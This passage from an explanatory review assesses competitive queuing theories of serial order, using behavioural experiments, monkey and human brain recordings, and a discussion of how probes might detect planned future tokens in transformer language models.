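All six effects for early items were statistically reliable, but none of the effects for late items were. Only one of the five models predicts this pattern, the one that combines a gradient, position marking and suppression. Farrell and Lewandowsky found the same pattern in 2004 with letters and digits, and Hurlstone reports that it also holds for faces.

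Hurlstone and Hitch then fitted all five models to the 26 people who had recalled nine locations without groups. They gave each model a weight, which estimates the probability that it is the best of the five. With a penalty for its additional parameters, the combined model had an average weight of 0.66, compared with 0.19 for position marking with growing noise and 0.12 for the gradient with suppression. Under a stricter penalty, the combined model's weight was 0.56. The flat prediction for late items does not depend on careful tuning. Over a wide range of settings, 91 percent of the model's slopes were within 100 milliseconds of zero, about the same as the 92 percent observed in the participants.

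"Flat" here means only that the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Five of the six estimates were positive, and in the first experiment more than a third of the combinations of person and displacement had no data, because long-distance errors are rare. The simulations covered only the choice layer. In a full network, the plan would keep changing while the items compete, which might change the predicted times.

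A larger limitation is that all five models use the same competition to select a response. None is a chaining model or a version of CRU, which did not exist yet. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what kind of plan a competitive queue would need, but much weaker evidence that people use one.

Response times can rule out a proposed plan that fits the errors well. In further simulations, Hurlstone and Hitch found that the primacy gradient has to be in the items' activations. If the associations between items and positions grow weaker along the list instead, the model wrongly predicts that late items become slower with distance. The macaque model builds its gradient this way, yet it accounted for the monkey's errors very well.

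The experiments also complicate the case for position codes. CRU could not explain why digits recalled in the wrong group tend to keep their position within the group, but Hurlstone and Hitch found no increase in such errors when they grouped locations. These errors made up 5 percent of transpositions without grouping and 4 percent with it in the first experiment, and 13 percent and 11 percent in the third. Hurlstone lists the effect as absent for visual sequences too, so the strongest objection to CRU may apply only to verbal material. Grouping still reduced swaps between groups and made people pause before each new group. Hurlstone and Hitch suggest that people code a location's position in the whole sequence but not its position within a group.

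### Interrupting a plan

Another way to study a plan is to interrupt people before they produce the planned items and test which items are easiest to produce or interfere most with something else.

In one experiment, 60 students at Washington State University planned two joystick movements, such as left and then up, and held the plan in memory. A colored symbol then appeared, and they had to make a quick movement to the left or right before carrying out the plan. When the quick movement matched the first planned movement, it took 570 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 when it went the opposite way. When it matched the second planned movement, it took 547 milliseconds, compared with 554 when it went the opposite way, a difference too small to be reliable. The usual explanation for the delay is that making a movement that is also in the plan reactivates the plan, and people then need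 time to inhibit it.

The first movement was apparently more active than the second before either began, as an activation gradient requires. But with only two movements, a gradient can't be distinguished from a plan in which the first item is special. The result also doesn't show that the second movement was active at all, so it is compatible with a simple chain too.

Mantziara and colleagues (2021) interrupted people who were preparing a sequence of finger presses and had them make one of the presses. Performance on these probes followed the intended order of the presses, which is better evidence for a gradient than a comparison of two movements. The differences between positions grew with longer preparation, so a plan may look flatter if the probe comes early. These differences had no reliable link with speed.

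Typing experiments can compare familiar and unfamiliar sequences. In *Hierarchical Control and Skilled Typing*, Crump and Logan (2010) presented a word and then had people type a single letter. People typed the word's first, middle and last letters faster than letters chosen at random. Spoken words had the same effect, so the advantage did not depend on having just seen the letter. After a random string of consonants, however, the middle and last letters had no advantage. This fits Rhodes's model, in which practice allows all the items of a sequence to become active at once, and is hard to reconcile with a simple chain. But participants typed only one letter, and a word could make its letters easier to find without any plan to type the whole word.

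Behmer and Crump (2017) probed typists while they copied a paragraph. A signal usually prompted them to type the next letter, but sometimes one a few places back or ahead. Response times and errors suggested graded activation of upcoming letters and rapid deactivation of letters further back. This is probably the closest behavioral evidence comes to showing parallel activation, a gradient and suppression in the same task. A context signal that moves along the text would also favor nearby letters, but without suppression it should favor recent letters as well as upcoming ones.

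Retrieval by context explains some results as well as competitive queuing does. Sevald and Dell (1994) had people repeat pairs of words as fast as they could. People were slower when the words began with the same sounds, as in "cat" and "cab", and faster when they ended alike, as in "cat" and "bat". If the preceding sounds cue the next one, "ca" should cue both "t" and "b", which then compete. Competitive queuing can also explain the slowdown, if the shared beginning reactivates the rest of the other word. In typing, words that share their first keystrokes are faster overall, but the keystroke right after the shared part, where a chain or a context has two possible continuations, comes slightly late.

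### Free recall

Competitive queuing is a worse fit for free recall, where people can recall items in any order. *An Analysis of Latency and Interresponse Time in Free Recall* reports four experiments in which the pauses between responses grew as recall went on, and their length was a simple function of how many items people had yet to recall. In serial recall, people tend to speed up toward the end. Competitive queuing offers a natural explanation for this, because each item it suppresses leaves one fewer competitor.

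The longer pauses make sense if people keep retrieving items they have already named. Suppose someone draws words at random from a set of ten and rejects any they have already said. The first draw always produces a new word. After naming five, they need two draws on average to find another, and for the last word they need ten. A resampling model slows down in a similar way because named items stay active in it, which is probably why Davelaar found that it fitted the pauses better than competitive queuing did. The model was also sensitive to the size of the set being searched, and it accounted for the performance of patients with Alzheimer's or Huntington's disease.

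People may have no queue to work through when no order is required, so the result is not a strong objection to competitive queuing as a theory of planned sequences. But it counts against using the theory to explain everything people produce one item at a time. A system could activate many items in parallel and avoid repeating itself without suppressing anything in a plan.

If free recall is modeled as a race between items, the first item recalled may have won because it had a head start, because its activation grew faster, or because noise happened to favor it. These explanations can predict the same choices. Osth and Farrell (2019), in *Using Response Time Distributions and Race Models to Characterize Primacy and Recency*, showed that the full distribution of response times, not just the average, helps to distinguish them.

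The same problem affects serial recall. In the worked example, B would beat A exactly as often if the gap between their activations and the standard deviation of the noise both doubled. We can estimate the size of the gap relative to the noise from errors, but measuring the activations themselves requires recordings from inside the system.

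## Evidence from recordings of brain activity

### Monkeys copying shapes

In 2002, Bruno Averbeck and colleagues published brain recordings from monkeys in which a planned sequence looked much like a competitive queue. They had taught two monkeys to copy triangles, squares, trapezoids and upside-down triangles with a joystick, drawing the sides of each shape in a fixed order. According to Rhodes and colleagues, who included Averbeck, the monkey first held a cursor in a starting circle for one second. A shape then appeared on the right half of the screen, and the monkey copied it on the left half, earning juice if the cursor stayed within invisible corridors. The same shape came up many times in a row, so the monkey could usually prepare its drawing during the wait.

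Averbeck and colleagues used the acceleration of the monkey's hand to divide each drawing into segments, one for each side of the shape. Electrodes recorded small groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers averaged each group's activity during each segment to get a typical pattern for that segment. With groups of 3 to 22 neurons, a decoder based on such patterns identified the segment in progress 60 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers then looked for the same patterns in the activity before the monkey began to draw.

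The patterns for all the segments were present at once, ranked in strength by the order of drawing, with the first segment's pattern the strongest. Once the monkey had drawn a segment, its pattern weakened and the next one became the strongest. Rhodes and colleagues also report that the total activation grew more slowly than the number of segments in the plan and eventually stopped growing, much as Grossberg's ceiling on activity requires. Several of them had built competitive queuing models, and they considered the match strong support for the theory.

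The recordings rule out a simple chain, in which the third side of a square should not be active before the first is drawn. They are less decisive against the other rivals, because chains with remote links and CRU, Logan's context retrieval theory, also begin with a gradient. A drop in a segment's strength after it is drawn is also weaker evidence of response suppression than it seems, because a context signal that moves on to the next position reduces support for that segment without inhibiting it.

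It is also unclear what the patterns represented. The second side of a square was always drawn second, so its pattern could represent a particular stroke, a place in the order, or both. *Neural activity in prefrontal cortex during copying geometrical shapes* reports that, in the same kind of task, the shape affected the activity of 46 percent of single cells, the segment's serial position 43 percent, its direction 32 percent, and its length 16 percent. Much of the pattern for the second side of a square therefore probably represented its place in the order.

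### Five finger presses from memory

In *Neural Competitive Queuing of Ordinal Structure Underlies Skilled Sequential Action*, Kornysheva, Bush and colleagues (2019) looked for the same gradient in people, using an experiment designed to separate movements from positions. Sixteen adults spent two days learning four sequences of five finger presses. The sequences combined two finger orders with two timing patterns, with target intervals of 0.55 to 1.3 seconds. Each person's four sequences all began with the same finger. On the third day, the participants produced the sequences from memory during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity creates outside the head. They saw an abstract image indicating which sequence to prepare, then a signal to start about two seconds later. They pressed the fingers in the wrong order or left the sequence incomplete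 on only 2 percent of trials.

Kornysheva and colleagues trained a classifier on the readings of the 275 sensors in the 10 milliseconds before each press, so that it learned to tell the five presses apart. With equal numbers of examples of each press, the probability such a classifier gives to press $k$ for a new reading $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$P(k \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{e^{-d_k^2/2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{-d_j^2/2}}, \qquad d_k^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k)$$

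where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is the average reading before press $k$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the sensors vary together. The closer the reading is to a press's average, the more probability that press receives. The five probabilities always add up to 1, so each would be 20 percent if the classifier had nothing to go on.

They then applied the classifier to the preparation period and averaged the probabilities over the last second before the signal. Press 1 had the highest probability, followed by presses 2, 3 and 4. The position of a press had a large effect on its probability (F = 42.2, p < 0.001). The drop from each press to the next was reliable up to press 4, but the difference between presses 4 and 5 was not (t = 1.78, p = 0.19). The result supports a gradient over the first four presses, with the fifth either level with the fourth or too close to it to separate.

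One possible explanation is that the fingers were already tensing, the first one most. Kornysheva and colleagues recorded four muscles of the right hand and forearm at the same time and ran the same analysis on those recordings. Only the pattern for the first press stood out, with no sign of a gradient among the other four presses.

Slow drift in brain signals is an unlikely explanation for the gradient. Signals recorded close together in time tend to look alike, and the preparation period is closer to the first press than to the fifth, so drift could favor the earlier presses. But drift should also make the pattern for each press grow steadily stronger as the press approaches. Instead, the differences between the presses jumped when the image appeared, and the probabilities for presses 2 to 5 did not rise reliably during the last second. The average patterns for those four presses even correlated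 negatively with activity during preparation. The negative correlation is good evidence against drift, but it also makes it harder to say that the brain was holding weak versions of the later patterns. Judged by plain correlation, all four patterns were poor matches for the preparatory activity, although the classifier may detect similarities that plain correlation misses.

People with a steeper gradient made fewer finger errors (r = −0.51) and smaller timing errors (r = −0.60). Competitive queuing predicts the link with finger errors, because noise is less likely to reverse the order of two movements when the gap between their activations is wider. But with only 16 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.80 to −0.02, so the link could be strong or almost absent. Only 5 of the 16 had better timing on trials where their own gradient was steeper. Kornysheva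 and colleagues suggest that the gradient reflects a strategy of skilled performers, and that later steps between planning and movement can still cause errors.

The theory also predicts that the gradient will be out of order before an order error. The analysis could not test this prediction because it used only trials with the correct finger order.

### Fingers or positions

To find out whether the gradient represented fingers or positions in the sequence, Kornysheva and colleagues trained the classifier on one sequence and tested it on another. Suppose the first sequence is thumb, index, ring, middle, little, and the second is thumb, little, middle, index, ring. A classifier trained on the first sequence learns the index finger as "press 2". If the brain queues fingers during preparation, "press 2" should be only the fourth strongest before the second sequence, because the index finger now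 comes fourth. If the brain queues positions, "press 2" should still be the second strongest.

It stayed in second place. The table shows the results for all four tests. The second column gives the share of the variation in probability that press position explains. The later columns give the t statistic for each step down the gradient, which must reach about 2.5 to be reliable after correction for four comparisons.

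| Test sequence | Variation explained | Press 1 to 2 | Press 2 to 3 | Press 3 to 4 | Press 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 74% | 4.62 | 4.57 | 4.51 | 1.78 |
| New finger order, same timing | 64% | 4.06 | 3.29 | 3.97 | 0.98 |
| Same finger order, new timing | 69% | 4.22 | 3.57 | 4.22 | 1.69 |
| New finger order, new timing | 66% | 4.05 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 1.58 |

The gradient remained even when both the fingers and the timing changed, so most of it must reflect ordinal position. Kornysheva and colleagues also trained classifiers on all the sequences together to recognize a finger, an interval or a position, and the gradient was clearest for position.

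The gaps between the presses shrank when the finger order changed, so the fingers contributed to them. But the gaps also shrank when only the timing changed and the finger order stayed the same, so part of the shrinkage may come from testing on a different sequence. The rest could come from queued fingers, or from a code for combinations such as "index finger in second place", as in Botvinick and Plaut's network. Kornysheva and colleagues acknowledge that this network could also produce their gradient, even though it contains no explicit queue.

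Finger identity mattered much more during the presses. The classifier's peaks for presses 2 to 5 were lower when the finger order had changed, but not when only the timing had changed.

These results weaken the claim that the items themselves are queued. Kornysheva and colleagues think they mainly detected the context layer, which contains overlapping position codes but no fingers, and that this layer then activates the finger presses to different degrees. The second step is an inference from the theory, because a gradient that is the same for every sequence can't specify which finger comes second. The experiment is good evidence that the brain prepares a template of positions before a sequence starts, but much weaker evidence for a queue of fingers.

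### What a decoder can mistake for a gradient

A classifier can also report a gradient when only one item is active. Suppose that the brain prepares only the first press, so that $\mathbf{x}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ exactly, and that the patterns for neighboring presses resemble each other. Let the similarity be 0.80 between neighbors, 0.64 at two places, 0.51 at three and 0.41 at four. If each pattern has a squared length of 2 on the classifier's scale, then $d_k^2/2$ is 2 times one minus the similarity, and the formula above gives these probabilities:

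| | Press 1 | Press 2 | Press 3 | Press 4 | Press 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to press 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Probability | 35% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 11% |

Nothing is queued in this example, yet the probabilities fall in the right order, and the last step is the smallest and so the hardest to detect, as in the real data. The similarity between neighboring presses could come from the movements, if they use related muscles, or from signals that change gradually over the sequence, such as a position code, rising fatigue or the approach of the end. Changing the finger order removes most of the similarity between movements, so movements alone can't explain what Kornysheva and colleagues found. Similar position codes can explain it, and the test can't remove them. Averbeck's monkeys drew each shape in only one order, so that experiment excludes neither explanation.

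Averaging across trials can also create a false gradient. If only press 1 were active on most trials and only press 2 on some others, the average would show both, with press 1 more active. Kornysheva and colleagues examined individual trials and found the gradient on most of them, especially in the more accurate participants. But each trial's value was an average over a full second. Participants who silently ran through the sequence during that second, and spent longer on the early presses, could produce the same gradient with only one press active at a time.

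Pooling neurons can mislead in a similar way. The review *The Monitoring and Control of Task Sequences in Human and Non-Human Primates* points out that many neurons respond briefly at a single position in a sequence. If the neurons for later positions respond more strongly, the pooled activity appears to ramp up even though few individual neurons do.

### A separate place for each rank

In the simplest competitive queue, each item has one code, and only its strength depends on when it is due. *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports a different arrangement. Two monkeys watched two or three of six locations on a ring light up in turn, waited 2.5 to 4 seconds, and then looked at the same locations in the same order. A microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from 3,609 neurons in one monkey and 1,716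 in the other.

During the last second of the wait, each rank in the sequence had its own subspace. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of all possible activity patterns. When two subspaces are at right angles, activity can change in one without affecting the other, even if the same neurons contribute to both. The activity $\mathbf{h}$ of the whole population was close to a sum with one term for each rank:

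$$\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{3} \lambda_r\, U_r\, \mathbf{v}(x_r)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}(x_r)$ is a two-dimensional code for the location at rank $r$, with the six locations arranged in a ring, as on the screen. The matrix $U_r$ places that ring in the subspace for rank $r$, and $\lambda_r$ sets its size. Patterns built this way had similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.99 with the patterns from one monkey's recordings. The fit was less clear for the other monkey's three-item sequences.

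This is slot coding, with the three subspaces as the slots. A decoder trained to read the location at rank 1 did very poorly at rank 2. It did work on new sequences and on sequences of a different length, so the subspaces were not tied to particular sequences. Many individual neurons preferred one location at rank 1 and a different one at rank 2. These differences between ranks contradict the fifth signature of a competitive queue, that an item's representation stays the same wherever it falls in the sequence.

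Yet $\lambda_r$ also fell from the first rank to the third, forming a gradient. The order does not depend on this gradient, since the subspaces already keep the ranks apart. It may just reflect weaker memory for later items, which the monkeys also recalled less accurately. The subspaces were not quite at right angles. Neighboring ranks overlapped more than distant ones, and ranks 2 and 3 overlapped more than ranks 1 and 2. Xie and colleagues argue that this overlap explains why the monkeys mostly swapped neighboring items and did so more often later in the sequence. Competitive queuing explains the same errors by gaps in strength that shrink along the sequence, so a gradient and swaps between neighbors are not enough to identify a queue.

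The prefrontal cortex also does not always represent the first item most strongly. Warden and Miller (2007) studied memory for objects seen one after another and found that the representation of each object weakened with time, so the most recent object had the strongest one. They suggest that these differences in strength could encode the order. A competitive queue that started with these strengths would produce the objects in reverse order. They also found that adding a second object changed the representation of the first in ways they could not predict, which is hard to reconcile with the simple sum that Xie and colleagues found.

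Slots have an advantage when items repeat. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which monkeys steered a cursor through a maze. Before the monkey moved, different groups of prefrontal neurons represented different combinations of move and step. For example, one group was active for "left" as the second move and another for "left" as the third. Slots can therefore hold the plan "up, left, left" without the extra mechanism that a competitive queue needs for repeats.

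In 2025, James Whittington and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of "activation slots", in which every item of a sequence is active at once in its own subspace. They also showed that these slots are mathematically equivalent to certain models that represent one item at a time. Donnarumma and colleagues, who include Whittington, extended the theory from memory to planning. Their model has a separate pool of simulated neurons for each step of the plan. When the model receives a start and a goal, the pools exchange signals until they settle on a consistent route.

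While the model planned the route "up, left, left", the neurons for all three moves became more active together, and activity rose fastest in those for the first move. Donnarumma and colleagues note that this resembles competitive queuing, although they had not built a queue into the model. A recording made early in planning could therefore show a gradient even in a system that uses slots. The gradient in this model arises because activity rises faster for earlier moves, so it should shrink as the later moves catch up. Kornysheva and colleagues did not find that it shrank in the second before movement, and in the experiment by Mantziara and colleagues, longer preparation increased the differences between positions. A difference in planning speed therefore probably does not fully explain the gradient, at least for finger sequences.

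### Differences between brain areas

Different parts of the brain may well use different schemes. Kornysheva and colleagues traced their gradient to the right side of the brain, in the area around the hippocampus and parts of the cerebellum. The motor and sensory areas that control the right hand gave the best decoding of a press as it happened, but showed no gradient beforehand. This suggests that the order is set outside the areas that produce the movements.

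*The Hippocampus Preorders Movements for Skilled Action Sequences* (Yewbrey and Kornysheva, 2024) followed this up with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and locates deep activity more precisely than MEG. Twenty-four people learned four sequences, again built from two finger orders and two timings. On half of the trials in the scanner, the signal to start never came, which let the researchers separate planning from movement. Activity in the hippocampus during planning predicted the upcoming finger order, whatever the timing. The cerebellum became more active, especially during the presses, but its activity carried no information about which sequence it was. This doesn't fit well with the cerebellar source in the MEG experiment.

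All the sequences a person learned began with the same finger, so the hippocampus must have carried some information about later presses. But the classifier only had to tell one order from the other, and it could have done that using a single signal that identified the whole sequence. The result therefore doesn't show that representations of the separate presses were active, let alone in graded strengths.

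Findings from the motor cortex conflict. Andrew Zimnik and Mark Churchland recorded from monkeys making two quick reaches in a row and proposed in 2021 that the motor cortex prepares each reach independently. As *Future movement plans interact in sequential arm movements* describes their proposal, preparation for the next reach takes place in a subspace at right angles to the one controlling the current reach, so the two can run at the same time without interfering. In this scheme, some other area keeps track of the order, so the motor cortex only has to start preparing the next movement in time and doesn't need to rank a whole sequence.

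Other work finds more sequence information in the motor cortex. *Multiplicative joint coding in preparatory activity for reaching sequence* cites experiments in which most motor cortex neurons responded to both the target of a reach and its place in the order, and in which the population carried information about the sequence before movement began. By contrast, *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes functional MRI results in people in which the primary motor cortex's activity during a sequence was just a combination of its patterns for the single movements, while premotor and parietal areas carried information about the sequence as a whole. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Two reaches in quick succession can merge into one action, whereas Kornysheva's participants had to wait at least half a second between presses.

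A neighboring area, the supplementary motor area, has neurons that fit several theories. Rhodes and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys pushed, pulled and turned a handle in different orders. Some neurons were active only before one particular sequence, and others responded to a position in the sequence, whatever the movement. A third type fired between two specific movements, such as after a push if a pull came next, but not if a turn did. A chain would need cells of this third type, so the area may contain both links between movements and position codes.

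Two results from 2026 concern the separate codes for items and positions that many competitive queuing models need. Schenkman (2026), in *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems*, reports that when monkeys drew complex shapes, their brain activity reflected the patterns for the simpler component shapes. The researchers recorded from eight areas and found these reusable codes in one, the ventral premotor cortex. *Neural signatures of serial order access in verbal working memory* found that humans have codes for serial position that are independent of the items' spatial layout. These codes were in the premotor cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, a region toward the back of the brain. If the premotor cortex holds both kinds of code, it would be a good place to look for a queue of actions, but neither result includes a test for graded strengths before the first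 response.

Nearly all this evidence is correlational, but *Microstimulation of Frontal Cortex Can Reorder a Remembered Spatial Sequence* (Histed and Miller, 2006) reports a direct intervention. While monkeys held two locations in memory, the researchers passed a weak current through the supplementary eye field, a frontal area involved in eye movements. The monkeys still remembered both locations, but the stimulation changed the order in which they looked at them. This could happen in a competitive queue if the current strengthened one item enough to overtake the other, or in a slot system if the current disturbed the assignment of locations to slots. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record the strengths of both items while changing them, and stop the current before the first response to see whether the new order persisted.

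## What a competitive queue would look like inside a transformer

Histed and Miller could reorder a monkey's memory of two locations with an electric current, but they could not see how the current affected the strength of either location. Researchers can study such effects much more easily in a transformer, because they can read every hidden state, change any of them, and rerun the same text repeatedly. But they first need to know what to look for, because competitive queuing describes nodes and layers that a transformer doesn't have.

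### Matching the parts

The planning layer needs a strength for every item. A hidden state has no separate node for each word, but it can represent words as directions. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the direction for word $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, the word's activation is

$$a_i(t) = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_t$$

In "The Lord is a loving shepherd", a competitive queue at the word "a" would give "loving" the highest value, "shepherd" a lower one and "piano" roughly zero.

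Softmax and sampling are the obvious counterpart of the choice layer. With Burgess's softmax approximation, the gap of 0.20 between A and B in the earlier example corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 between two tokens' scores at temperature 1. Noise in a competitive queue can disturb the plan itself, but the only randomness in a transformer is in the final draw of a token. If the program always takes the top-scoring token, any ordering error must come from the hidden states, where researchers can look for it.

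Response suppression might appear as a lower score for a word the model has just produced. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, lower the scores of words already in the text, but this doesn't require a plan.

The context signal would have to come from information about position. A transformer receives each token's position in the text, but this differs from an item's place in a list, since items can be several tokens long. Models also seem to compute the order of items. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a direction in the hidden states of Llama2-7B, a small open model, that tracks the order in which a text introduces items. Moving a state along this direction changed which item's attribute the model retrieved. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models retrieve stated facts by their order of mention, and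 that the codes for this order carry over to new texts and are closer together in the middle of a list, as in Henson's start-end model of human memory. Both results concern items the text has already mentioned, so they establish only that a suitable position code exists, not that models use it to order upcoming words.

### Where the match breaks down

A competitive queue with a static gradient keeps track of which items it has already produced only by suppressing them. A transformer has a better record because it can read its own output. To write the third item of a list, it can work out its place from the two items already in the text, then retrieve the third. It doesn't need to suppress anything or hold the third item in advance.

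A queue also has to keep the waiting items active until their turn comes. A transformer can instead store an item at one position and retrieve it later. It could prepare "shepherd" at "Lord", carry no trace of it in the state at "a", and fetch it through attention at "loving". A researcher who examined only the state at "a" would miss this plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that most of the models they tested on rhyming couplets did something similar. Throughout the second line, these models drew on the stored state of the word that ended the first.

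The size of a network's hidden state can affect whether the network keeps an item there or retrieves it through attention. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory Search* (2025) compared a theory of human memory, in which a changing context cues each item, with networks that recall lists. These networks are a forerunner of the transformer. One with a hidden state of 32 numbers retrieved the first item through attention, while one with 128 numbers kept it in the hidden state.

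The match is also poor at the final step. In a competitive queue, the waiting items have the next-highest activations when the current item is chosen. In a language model, any probability on "shepherd" when the next word is "loving" increases the training loss. If the activations from the earlier example (1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51) were token scores at a temperature of 1, the correct first word would get a probability of only 32 percent. Training should therefore lower the final scores of waiting words. If a language model has a queue, the best place to look for it is in the middle layers, with the last few layers acting as the choice layer.

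### Why next-token training could produce lookahead

Next-token prediction doesn't directly reward a plan. At each position $j$, training computes a loss $\ell_j$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. Because of attention, the losses at later positions also depend on the computations at earlier ones. Let $\theta_i$ stand for the parameters as they act at position $i$, although the model uses the same ones everywhere. The gradient that guides the adjustment is then

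$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Bigl( \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j \Bigr)$$

The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the second changes the computation at "a" in ways that improve the predictions at "loving" and later positions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for the information about later tokens that researchers had found in hidden states. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is of no use there but helps at later positions. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later predictions. To separate the two, they used myopic training, which removes the part of the gradient that adjusts computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. A myopic model can leave only breadcrumbs,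 so how much worse it performs than an ordinary model measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and at each step has to produce

$$y_n = \begin{cases}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] x_n & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The input indicates which case applies. A two-layer model can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better to compute each one when its number arrives and store it. The ordinary models did this even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90 percent of the stored sines are never needed. Their error at that setting was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

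Wu and colleagues got a different result with ordinary text when they trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens. With normal training, its loss was 3.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 3.8 percent for the correct token. With myopic training, the loss was 3.40, a probability of 3.3 percent. A version that could use only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. Breadcrumbs therefore explain nearly all of that benefit in a model this size.

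Wu and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up. They started from models that had already had ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from having to unlearn features that myopic training doesn't support. Still, the trend is a reason to look for queues in large models.

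*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a feature into three parts. The direct part comes from the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from later tokens that use the feature through attention. The third part, circuit sharing, arises because the model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature learned for use at "loving" may also appear at "a", where it does nothing.

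The third part, the shared one, was important in a model that Rofin and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The model represented even squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. For those squares, the direct part had no reliable effect, the pre-cached part had a small positive effect, and the shared part had a larger one.

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. The ordinary models had a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap six times as large as GPT-2's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pre-caching matters mainly in larger models, although the texts and the training also differed. Both kinds of model learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well, but pre-caching mattered for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

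For Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters that was too costly to retrain, Rofin and colleagues used a substitute. They removed one sparse feature at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's prediction of each later token $j$. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high for features that mostly affect later tokens. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on features with a high $Q$. Rofin and colleagues conclude that lookahead comes mostly from breadcrumbs and not from planning. For ordinary text that seems right, at least in a model of this size. But a map trained on ordinary text will mostly learn common phrases, and the result may not hold for rhymes or lists, where a later word constrains the text more strongly.

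The task seems to affect how much information a model holds about distant tokens. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held a good deal about distant ones, even with ordinary next-token training. *LightMTP* (2026) tested models that were also trained to predict later tokens, and found that beyond a certain point, better anticipation made next-token predictions worse at the scale tested.

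A trace of "shepherd" at the word "a" could therefore be preparation, a breadcrumb, or a by-product of shared parameters. Any of these could be part of a competitive queue, as long as the trace's strength helps determine when the model outputs "shepherd".

### Two false positives

Suppose a probe reads the state at "a" and gets the next word right 70 percent of the time. After each correct word, it has a 70 percent chance of getting the following one right, but after one miss it gets all the rest wrong. Its accuracy for a word $k$ places ahead is $0.7^k$, or 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34 for the first three words. This decline reflects only how predictable the text is, but it looks like an activation gradient. Real probes do lose accuracy with distance, so the two could be confused in practice.

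High probe accuracy can also be misleading. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model counting 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe might find later numbers in the model's hidden state, but the model doesn't need a plan to produce them.

Researchers can largely avoid the first problem by using lists that the model reproduces almost perfectly. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, predictability alone gives 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 for the first four words. A much steeper decline would need another explanation.

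The second false positive comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word. Suppose that after "The Lord is a", the model gives "loving" a probability of 0.6, "jealous" 0.3 and "shepherd" 0.1. The three words are ranked, but they are alternatives for one place. After the model produces "loving", "jealous" doesn't move up to become the next word. "Shepherd" may well come next, but only because it often follows "loving".

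Items waiting in a competitive queue also compete for the current position. They form a queue because they keep their strengths after the winner is removed. A language model's output scores can't serve as the queue, because the program discards them after picking each word. To rule out words that are only competing to come next, researchers can measure activations at a point where none of the list words could come next. For example, if the model always begins its answer with "Here is the list:", no list word is a serious candidate at "Here", where the next word is "is".

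### One decoder for every distance

Researchers looking for future words often train a separate probe for each look-ahead distance. In ordinary text, for example, Ma and Rui predicted the token $k$ places ahead with

$$\mathbf{p}_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_k)$$

where each distance has its own weights $W_k$ and constants $\mathbf{b}_k$. Each probe therefore learns its own scale. Suppose the state at "a" holds "loving" at full strength and "shepherd" at half strength. The probe for the second word can compensate by doubling its weights, and if there is little noise, both probes will be equally accurate. They would hide a real gradient. Separate probes can also differ in accuracy when the two words are equally strong, simply because one is harder to predict from the text.

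A single decoder avoids this problem. Researchers can train it on states where the model is about to produce a word, then apply it unchanged to earlier states. Kornysheva and colleagues did the equivalent with their MEG classifier. Because the same weights score every word in a given state, the strengths of "loving" and "shepherd" can be compared. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) used a similar method across layers instead of distances, training one probe on layers 20 to 31 of a transformer and testing it on layers 0 to 19.

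A shared decoder also tests whether a word has the same representation at every position in the sequence. Most theories of short-term memory assume it does, as *A fundamental limitation of the conjunctive codes learned in PDP models* points out.

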